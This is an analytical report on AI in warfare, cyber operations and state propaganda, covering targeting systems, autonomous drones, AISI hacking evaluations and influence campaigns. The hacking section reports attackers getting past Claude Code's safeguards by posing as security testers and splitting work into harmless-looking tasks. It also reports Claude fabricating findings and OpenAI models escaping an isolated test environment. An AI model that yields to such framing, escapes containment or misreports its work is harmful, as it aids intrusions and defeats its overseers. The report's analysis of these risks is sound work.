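In early tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the same corps. Its training images came mostly from deserts, and it did worse in other landscapes. The models have improved since then, but the Pentagon has not published newer error rates.

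Error rates matter more as target lists grow. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the army had used two systems in Gaza. The Gospel proposed buildings to bomb, and Lavender used surveillance data to score residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking each one. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* puts Lavender's false positive rate at 10%, which would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked. The Israeli army denies that it uses AI to identify militants and says Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence.

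### The Iran war

The largest test so far began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces, using Maven, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. This is hard to reconcile with 2003, when the American-led coalition launched about 1,700 air sorties, counting some 500 cruise missiles, on the day its main bombing campaign began. The comparison suggests that Maven reduced the staff needed for a large bombardment more than it increased the bombardment's size. American planners also had time to prepare, since Maven had proposed hundreds of targets before the war, according to people familiar with the programme who spoke to the Washington Post (News, *US used AI-powered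 system to identify targets in Iran*, 2026). The first day's average of one target every 86 seconds is therefore the rate of strikes and doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target.

At least one check failed on the first day, when American forces hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Sankar disputes that overreliance on AI was a cause and thinks human error is more likely. The Pentagon has not released its own findings, so AI's role in the mistake is unknown. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors.

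There is little sign that AI targeting has made strikes safer for civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that AI targeting reduced harm in Somalia, where American forces introduced the Maven software in December 2017. Shabibi also describes the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. A survivor, who lost an arm, says he and his two friends, who died, were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his account. It also keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so it is difficult to attribute any change in civilian deaths to the software.

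### Steering weapons after the signal is lost

In Ukraine both armies rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that pilots steer by live video from an onboard camera and usually crash into the target. Their weak point is the radio link. Russian units protect valuable equipment with jammers that drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings also block the signal, often just as the drone descends. Even a good link can have a delay of two or three seconds, in which a truck travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

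AI guidance takes over for this last stretch. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the target from frame to frame, while another controls the flight. Because the software can lock on from about a kilometre away, the drone is already steering itself when it enters the jammed zone.

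The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module for this, the TFL-1, for $50 to $100, less than 10% of the price of a typical FPV drone. The table gives published hit rates and a rough cost per hit, assuming a $1,000 drone and a $100 module.

| Guidance | Hit rate | Where the figure comes from | Approximate cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone, typical | 10–20% | CSIS interviews with Ukrainian military and makers | $6,700 at 15% |
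| Pilot alone, highly skilled | 30–50% | CSIS interviews with front-line operators | $2,500 at 40% |
| AI in the last stretch | 70–80% | CSIS interviews with Ukrainian military and makers | $1,500 at 75% |
| TFL-1, first combat strikes | About half of 20 | A drone pilot in the brigade that used it | $2,200 at 50% |

The combat result of ten hits in twenty strikes comes from Velhan, in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which also reports that all of the first ten test launches hit. Twenty strikes are too few to establish the true hit rate, which could plausibly be from about 27% to 73%. If it is nearer 50% than 75%, AI guidance roughly equals a very good pilot. That would still help an army short of good pilots, because soldiers can learn to use the guidance in a day or less. The interviewees also counted hits generously, since a guided drone will probably reach a tank but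 won't necessarily hit a part where the explosion would destroy it.

In 2026, Ukraine's Defence Ministry ran its first large comparison of drones that guide themselves to a target. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot's help. Six of seven manufacturers passed by hitting at least twice in three attempts, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. The test was lenient, because a drone that hits half the time would pass half the time.

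Ukraine adopted AI-guided drones slowly at first, ordering about 10,000 in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones in all. The ministry says that successful AI-guided strikes increased tenfold between January and September 2026. The technology has also spread to longer-range aircraft such as the Hornet, which can fly over 200 km. An unnamed defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months of 2026 and that AI guided most of their strikes. Eric Schmidt, one of the three men who proposed deterrence by sabotage, founded the Hornet's American maker. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, thinks these drones may prove decisive because they attack supply convoys far behind the front.

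### Drones that choose their own targets

In all these systems a person is supposed to choose the target, but Russia has begun to drop that step. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Its operators launched it towards a petrol station, and its software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, selected the exact point to hit. It struck an apartment building on the way. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, drawing on a New York Times investigation, quotes Kateryna Bondar of CSIS calling this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The drone flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals, so Ukrainian defenders had no link to jam.

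Ukraine may have gone further, and done so earlier. A Ukrainian drone developer says that in 2024 ten drones cut their radio links near Chasiv Yar, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some without any human decision. Kyiv had not confirmed the claim when Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) examined it. The Defence Ministry says a human still decides on every strike. But Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until shortly before the investigation appeared, told the New York Times that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea.

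The computer in the Molniya was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module for robots and cameras. Versions start at $249, and the one that investigators think they found in a Russian cruise missile has less than a tenth of an H100's speed. American controls on data-centre chips do not cover these modules. The United States restricts exports to Russia for military use, but Nvidia says the modules are available second-hand and that it cannot track them after the first sale. Ukrainian companies train their guidance models on small sets of images, so they do not need large data centres for training.

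Self-guiding drones provide some of the clearest evidence that AI matters in combat, but they depend least on the chips that Washington is trying to keep from China. This weakens one argument for the chip controls. A stronger case has to rest on command systems, which run much larger models, or on weapons that do not exist yet.

### Planning and command

During the Iran war, Maven used Anthropic's Claude, a large language model that Palantir had brought to classified networks in 2024. Analysts could ask it questions in ordinary language, have it look for patterns in thousands of detections, and get suggested courses of action. The Washington Post reported that Maven and Claude together supplied coordinates for possible targets in Iran, ranked them by importance and assessed the damage afterwards. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* reports that sources told the BBC language models also helped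 staff write one-page reports for their superiors. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official said American forces had also used Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in strikes on Iran.

Much of this evidence comes from anonymous officials, and none of it includes an error rate. The closest thing to a measurement is an unnamed intelligence official's estimate, quoted by CSIS, that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. That fiftyfold increase in speed would not produce fifty times as many strikes, because someone still has to check each target and an aircraft still has to reach it. After three weeks, the campaign in Iran had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS count in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The same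 forces had managed over 1,000 on the first day, so software speed was probably not what limited them.

By July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was reportedly telling Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces in November, and few tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His criticism is about strategy and doesn't establish how the United States would have fared without AI, but it does limit the premise that Feith and Amodei share. AI helped the United States hit its chosen targets in Iran, but the war went badly for reasons that better targeting did not fix.

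### Defence

Missile defence relied on automation long before modern AI, because a crew may have only seconds or minutes to react. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where an incoming rocket will land and doesn't fire an interceptor if the rocket is headed for open ground. In 2003, however, American Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, and a later Pentagon review found that the crews had learned to trust the software too much.

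AI has most recently mattered against the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches by the hundred. Ukraine now hunts Shaheds with small interceptor drones. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes the most automated version, in which the operator watches approaching drones on a screen, selects one and gives the order, and the interceptor flies to it, recognises it and destroys it. The Defence Ministry says that 95% of the process is automatic and that the system has succeeded in combat near Kharkiv. UNN's *Next-generation interceptors* quotes Ukraine's commander-in-chief as saying that interceptor drones of all kinds destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026, but that total does not show how many of the interceptors used AI.

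Ukraine can shoot down a Shahed for far less with interceptor drones than with a Patriot missile. Public estimates put a Shahed at roughly $20,000 to $50,000, a Ukrainian interceptor drone at a few thousand dollars, and a Patriot missile at about $4 million, around a hundred times as much as the Shahed it destroys. If an interceptor drone costs $3,000 and hits one time in three, Ukraine spends an average of $9,000 for each Shahed it brings down, less than Russia paid for it. Most of the saving comes from the cheap airframe, but AI adds to it by raising the hit rate and reducing the need for skilled pilots when hundreds of drones arrive in one night.

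Russia has responded with faster, jet-powered Shaheds. In the last full week of November 2026, Ukraine stopped about 83% of more than 1,900 drones, according to General Staff figures in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. It stopped 91% of the slower drones, including decoys, but only 77% of the jet-powered ones. Jet-powered drones made up nearly four-fifths of the roughly 320 that got through. Ukraine relies heavily on fighter aircraft to stop them, and bad weather and missile shortages hamper the defence. Yurii Butusov, who commands a Ukrainian drone company, says that his country's air defence is about a year behind the threats and that its machine-gun turrets should already have AI tracking, according to UA.News' *Butusow stwierdził, że rozwój obrony przeciwlotniczej na Ukrainie pozostaje w tyle*.

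Some defences against AI are simple. Around Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainians have put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles beside propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The Ukrainian and Russian armies also use decoys and camouflage, so developers have to retrain their models constantly on recent footage. An army at war collects that footage every day, whereas one that has not fought for decades, such as China's, has to get it some other way.

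### AI companies as military suppliers

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how much the Pentagon had come to depend on one model. A July 2025 contract had barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use", which would have removed both limits, and Anthropic refused. American policy does not ban autonomous weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves much to commanders' discretion.

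On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the military six months to stop using Claude. He also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually applied to companies from hostile countries. The military still used Claude in the war. It missed the deadline, and people familiar with the work told the BBC that Claude was supporting operations against Iran about a week before the Pentagon announced in October that it had stopped using the model, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*. Sankar says that Maven now runs on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

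A federal judge in California sided with Anthropic in August against the government's broader restrictions, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The Pentagon can therefore continue to exclude the company. Its research chief, Emil Michael, says the department will never again rely on a single model.

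Maven still relies on Palantir alone for the software around its models. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told officials that Maven would become a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. The department's request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for managing battles, according to CSIS.

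## Does AI favour attackers or defenders in hacking?

Outsiders can measure AI's ability to hack better than its value in combat, because a government laboratory can build a replica of a company's network and let a model attack it. British tests show that ability growing very fast in 2026, and hackers working for states have begun to use it. Whether they gain more than their targets depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology makes attacking easier than defending or the reverse. In hacking, much of that balance depends on how quickly people repair flaws that both sides can now find.

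### How AI takes part in an intrusion

An intrusion usually has five stages. The intruder begins with reconnaissance, working out what computers and services the target has, then looks for a flaw, such as a programming error or an unchanged default password. Exploiting the flaw gives control of one machine. That machine rarely holds anything valuable, so the intruder collects passwords from it, uses them to move through the network, and finally finds and copies the data.

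*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that until 2025 hackers mostly used AI as an assistant, for instance to write more convincing phishing emails. An AI agent, a model that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next, can carry out the stages of an attack itself. It can survey many targets at once, check their software for known flaws, write and test code that exploits a flaw, try out stolen passwords, and sort the copied files by their value to a spy.

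Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company noticed in September 2025. A group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored was using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless individually.

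Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as exploiting a flaw or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results.

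Some security researchers doubted the account because Anthropic published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses or samples of malicious code, that would let others recognise the same attackers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the account's promoters of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI developers have commercial reasons to advertise how dangerous their products are, and that the hackers' tools were mostly ordinary open-source software. The 80 to 90% figure is also uncertain, because Anthropic inferred it from the volume and pace of requests and "tactical work" has no agreed unit. But other companies and the FBI have since described similar attacks, so the basic claim now looks sound, though the percentage is still doubtful.

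### What governments have measured

In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described rapid progress on a simulated attack against a company. A year and a half earlier, the strongest models open to the public had barely got started on the attack, and now they could complete more than half of it. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of the results, a full attempt cost about £65, but no public model finished the attack. The models did badly at reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code), and defenders could detect their activity fairly easily.

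The next month, a model completed a comparable test, a 32-step simulated attack called The Last Ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs the test, estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By December AISI had built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

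| Model | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 22 of 32 steps on average, finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never finished |
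| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished all 12 runs |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts for Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra's.

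AISI also measures the length of the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI can no longer measure the best models well this way because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours.

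The conditions on Zero Energy favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching, and a misconfigured router let them start deeper inside the network than AISI intended. The network was also small and lacked the cloud services most companies use. But Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

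*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the outside testing firm Irregular, found that OpenAI's model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It was better at breaking in than the older GPT-5.6 Sol but about the same at evading detection, scoring 52% against 51%, which is good news for organisations that monitor for intrusions.

There is also one unplanned test on a real company. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards got out of a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a separate company.

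### What state hackers did with AI in 2026

Much of the evidence concerns Artex, an open-source network-testing tool, written by a Chinese engineer, that directs AI agents through the stages of an attack. On 21 October Microsoft reported that a Chinese state-aligned group it calls Storm-0940 had used Artex in a campaign against hundreds of organisations. Singh (2026) describes in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* how the group obtained credentials belonging to ConnectWise, an IT services firm, and tried them on its customers' systems. In some cases the group gained privileged access to cloud systems in under three hours.

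Most of the group's attempts failed. In one five-day burst it made more than 151,000 attempts to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations, and none succeeded, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains*. Automation made the guessing almost effortless, but the group got in by using stolen credentials.

Artex has no model of its own and relies on outside ones. The FBI examined attacker-controlled machines and found that they mostly used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, which are cheap, fairly capable and showed no observable guardrails when the user described the work as penetration testing. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* adds that the security firm CrowdStrike blamed another Chinese group for using Artex to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.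 Amazon's decoy computers recorded a campaign in which agents stole the keys to other people's AI accounts and used them to pay for more searching. Attackers with stolen keys can use American models without buying chips or opening an account.

Google's threat analysts reported in November that hackers were using AI to study software updates and build attacks on the flaws those updates fix. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes their chief analyst, John Hultquist, as saying attackers still mostly target known flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale". The NCSC said much the same about a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. North Korean hackers have also attacked through AI tools, changing Claude Code's settings on victims' computers so that starting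 it downloaded malware.

The most serious and least settled allegation came on 4 December, when the New York Times reported that American officials suspected hackers tied to China of using Artex to breach government systems, including networks used by the CIA and FBI. China denies it, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that the CIA system was unclassified and that investigators have not established whether the hackers took anything particularly sensitive.

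### What defenders have gained

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software before hackers had anything similar. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

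A developer can repair a flaw without building a working attack, so AI that is better at exploiting flaws mostly helps attackers, though it also helps a developer with thousands of reported flaws decide which to repair first. This supports Anthropic's decision to hold the model back. But the head start was short, because on 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

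AISI has tried the same approach on its own computers. Using under £150 of computing, a frontier model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

Formal verification can rule out a whole class of flaw, because a mathematical proof can cover every input of a given kind, whereas a test checks only some inputs. Such proofs used to take experts years, and the one for the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it had found. Each proof covers only the property it states. For example, one shows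 that certain programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but those programs could still let in an attacker who has stolen a password.

### Encryption

AI has also begun to find weaknesses in the mathematics that protects data. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so for those problems longer keys add much less protection than cryptographers had assumed. A panel of cryptographers found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the new American standards. The panel expects the attack to improve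 but still advises organisations to move to the new methods. The US standards agency, NIST, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

A second, unpublished set of discoveries concerns encryption in use today. The US National Security Agency said on 2 December that findings by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, but in a joint statement with other officials it said the risk was not immediate or widespread, according to The Straits Times. Britain's cyber agency confirmed that these findings are separate from Anthropic's papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. American officials urged a faster switch to post-quantum methods.

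Encryption is harder to repair than ordinary software. Both ends of every connection have to change, which takes years. Even after the repair, a spy agency that has stored messages encrypted with the old method can read them once it learns how to break that method. A country that found a way to break an encryption method and kept it secret would therefore have an advantage that its rivals could not fully undo.

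### Why a repair can protect everyone, and why it often comes late

Millions of organisations run identical copies of the same software, so one fix by its developer can protect all of them. The developer can also use AI to search the code for flaws before releasing it. According to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*, Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, thinks AI could improve security in the long run if suppliers do this, though he also expects it to make attacks easier and cheaper.

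A software patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing it shows everyone else where the flaw was. Hackers call a flaw that the developer has disclosed an n-day, and one the developer does not know about a zero-day. AI agents can now compare a program before and after a patch, identify the flaw and write code to exploit it, which makes n-days more useful to hackers.

Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google's analysis of public records, in which monthly disclosures of software flaws doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Hackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed that year, but the number exploited rose from 127 in all of 2025 (about 11 a month) to 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (about 18 a month). Google's researchers attribute most of the growth in exploitation to n-days, which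 are flaws that have already been publicly disclosed. In one case a defensive AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and hackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure.

A hypothetical example shows how much the speed of patching matters. Suppose that half of the organisations still at risk install a patch every T days, so the share unprotected after t days is 2^(−t/T). If attacks begin on day a, organisations are exposed to them for an average of (T ÷ ln 2) × 2^(−a/T) days.

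| Days for half to install the correction (T) | Day attacks begin (a) | Unprotected when attacks begin | Average days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 50% | 22 |
| 30 | 4 | 91% | 39 |
| 7 | 4 | 67% | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 0.7 |

If AI lets attackers start on day 4 instead of day 30, exposure nearly doubles. If organisations respond by installing patches in two days instead of thirty, it falls by about 98%. The example is too favourable to defenders, because some old equipment can never be patched, and twice as many disclosures mean twice as many patches to install. Haigh advises repairing flaws within hours and taking offline any old system that nobody can patch or monitor.

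### When both sides have the model, and when only one does

If attackers and defenders have the same model, defenders have some advantages. They have the source code, know their own networks and can run the model without having to avoid detection. At $168 a run, a company could attack itself every week for less than $9,000 a year. But an attacker needs only one way in and does not care about breaking something, while a company has to test each patch before installing it. Large software and cloud companies will probably gain because they can fix their own services centrally, often before outsiders know of a flaw, while organisations with old equipment and few specialists will probably lose. Even well-defended organisations can be harmed through a weak supplier, as ConnectWise's customers were.

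Defenders gain time if only they have the model. The Decoder reports AISI's finding that open-weight models trail closed models in hacking ability by about four months, down from six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests. If a developer released patches on the first day of a four-month lead, and half of the remaining users installed them each month, about 6% would still be unpatched at the end. AISI cautions that open-weight developers may take longer to match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The lead also depends on the closed models not being stolen. The Straits Times cites reports of security reviews that found Anthropic and OpenAI vulnerable to state hackers.

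Safeguards can instead favour attackers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its rules, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If such refusals also block legitimate testers, attackers get more help than defenders, because hackers using DeepSeek's models met almost no resistance. Washington can also cut off access for defenders outside the United States, as it briefly did with Anthropic's best models in June 2026.

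States both attack and defend. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw can report it, which protects its own country and its rivals, or keep it secret and use it for spying. The case for reporting gets stronger as a rival's model becomes more likely to find the same flaw, because keeping it secret is then less useful.

Feith and Amodei cite Mythos as a reason to deny China chips. The attacks of 2026 only partly support their argument, since the hackers mostly used cheap Chinese models and known weaknesses, and each attack needed little computing power. AISI's results are better evidence for it. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, but its successors, released within months, always did. A lead of a few months can therefore be the difference between a model that cannot break into a given network and one that reliably can. That lead protects the leading country only if its companies and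 agencies use those months to fix weaknesses.

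## Does AI make state propaganda more effective?

It is harder to tell whether propaganda has worked than whether a hack has, because a state can publish a million posts without changing anyone's mind. AI could help propagandists by making text, images and video cheaper to produce, by profiling individuals so that messages or threats fit them, and by holding conversations that change opinions. A state can also try to control what popular chatbots tell their users, either by censoring a model in training or by filling the web with material that models pick up. In experiments, conversations with AI have been very effective at changing minds, but most of the campaigns that investigators have exposed reached few people.

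### Cheaper production

Even GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, could write propaganda almost as persuasive as propaganda written by people. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes an experiment on 8,221 Americans in which researchers had GPT-3 write its own versions of six articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns. About 24% of people who had read no article agreed with the main claims, compared with 47% of those who read the originals and 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions.

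*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian-backed network. The site mostly copied other outlets' articles until September 2023, when its operators began rewriting them with a language model. The study compared nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the change. Output doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, and readers in a survey experiment found the later articles as persuasive as the earlier ones. Other factors may have contributed to the growth, and the study did not establish whether more people read the site.

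OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives a small example of why output and readership differ. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and six X accounts published one each. The most popular post got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

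### What exposed campaigns have reached

OpenAI can see what people type into ChatGPT, so its reports on banned accounts give an unusually close view of these campaigns. One user, whom OpenAI connects to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against the government's critics at home and abroad. The user described 300 operators in one province and thousands of fake accounts. One unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them (about 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could not verify these figures, but an operator reporting to superiors has little reason to understate success.

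The table lists other campaigns from that report and from two 2026 OpenAI reports, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*. OpenAI rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (no spread beyond one platform) to 6.

| Campaign | Likely origin | Use of AI | Reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | China | ChatGPT refused to plan it, and the campaign went ahead without it | At most 4 views for a YouTube video and 108 for a meme on the art site Pixiv | None given |
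| Posts against American data centres and tariffs | China | Comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, a fake think tank | Russia | Posts promoting its website | Few views, though related Telegram channels had 10,000–20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| Articles by an apparently invented scholar, "Dr Manuel Godsin" | Russia | Articles and Facebook posts | Publication on African news websites | Low 4 |

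The most successful of the four persuaded real news sites to publish its articles, and so borrowed their readers.

OpenAI catches only some campaigns, and an effective one might be better hidden. It also has a commercial interest in the data-centre case, because the campaign attacked an industry it depends on. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from Google's own products. It found that influence operators use AI for research, translation and satire, and that none of these attempts had produced "breakthrough capabilities". Microsoft counted more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content in July 2025, over twice as many as in July 2024, but this count doesn't measure whether the content was effective.

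Sadowski and Wahlstrom (2026), in *The Bear Necessities*, infer from Russia's growing use of influence campaigns that the Kremlin considers them cheap and successful. These campaigns may be cheap but unsuccessful.

### Profiles of individual targets

In August 2025 two researchers at Vanderbilt University published 399 pages of documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents describe a system called GoPro that collects posts, builds profiles of people and produces messages to influence them. It collects 1.8 million WeChat articles a day, along with millions of posts from X and Weibo, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. GovConExec's *China Using AI Firms for Sophisticated Propaganda Campaigns* reports that GoLaxy had profiles of over 2,000 American political figures and thought leaders. SC Media reports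 that the company uses DeepSeek's models. Older campaigns sorted voters into broad types with 10 or 20 variables, whereas GoLaxy designed fake personas for individual targets, according to The Record.

Vanderbilt University (2025) says GoLaxy apparently ran campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The company denied this to the New York Times, and Defense One (2025) notes no public confirmation that the government directly controls the company. The documents are largely GoLaxy's own description of its product, and nobody has measured the product's effect on opinion. The candidate Beijing opposed won Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, though he might have won by more without the interference.

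Detailed profiles may also be less useful for persuasion than GoLaxy's customers hope. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment in which 19 language models discussed politics with more than 42,000 people in Britain. The conversations moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, but tailoring the arguments to a person's attitudes and demographics added little.

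Profiles are more obviously useful for intimidation. The Chinese user whom OpenAI banned described a fake obituary and gravestone photos for a living dissident, and thousands of false complaints meant to get another critic's account restricted. The user claimed that some targets had posted less or stopped posting. These tactics don't need a large audience, so the low view counts in OpenAI's reports probably understate the harm.

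### Conversations that persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can persuade. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The debaters included four world champions, who chose the policies, did paid research beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

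| Persuader | Shift towards the argued position, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
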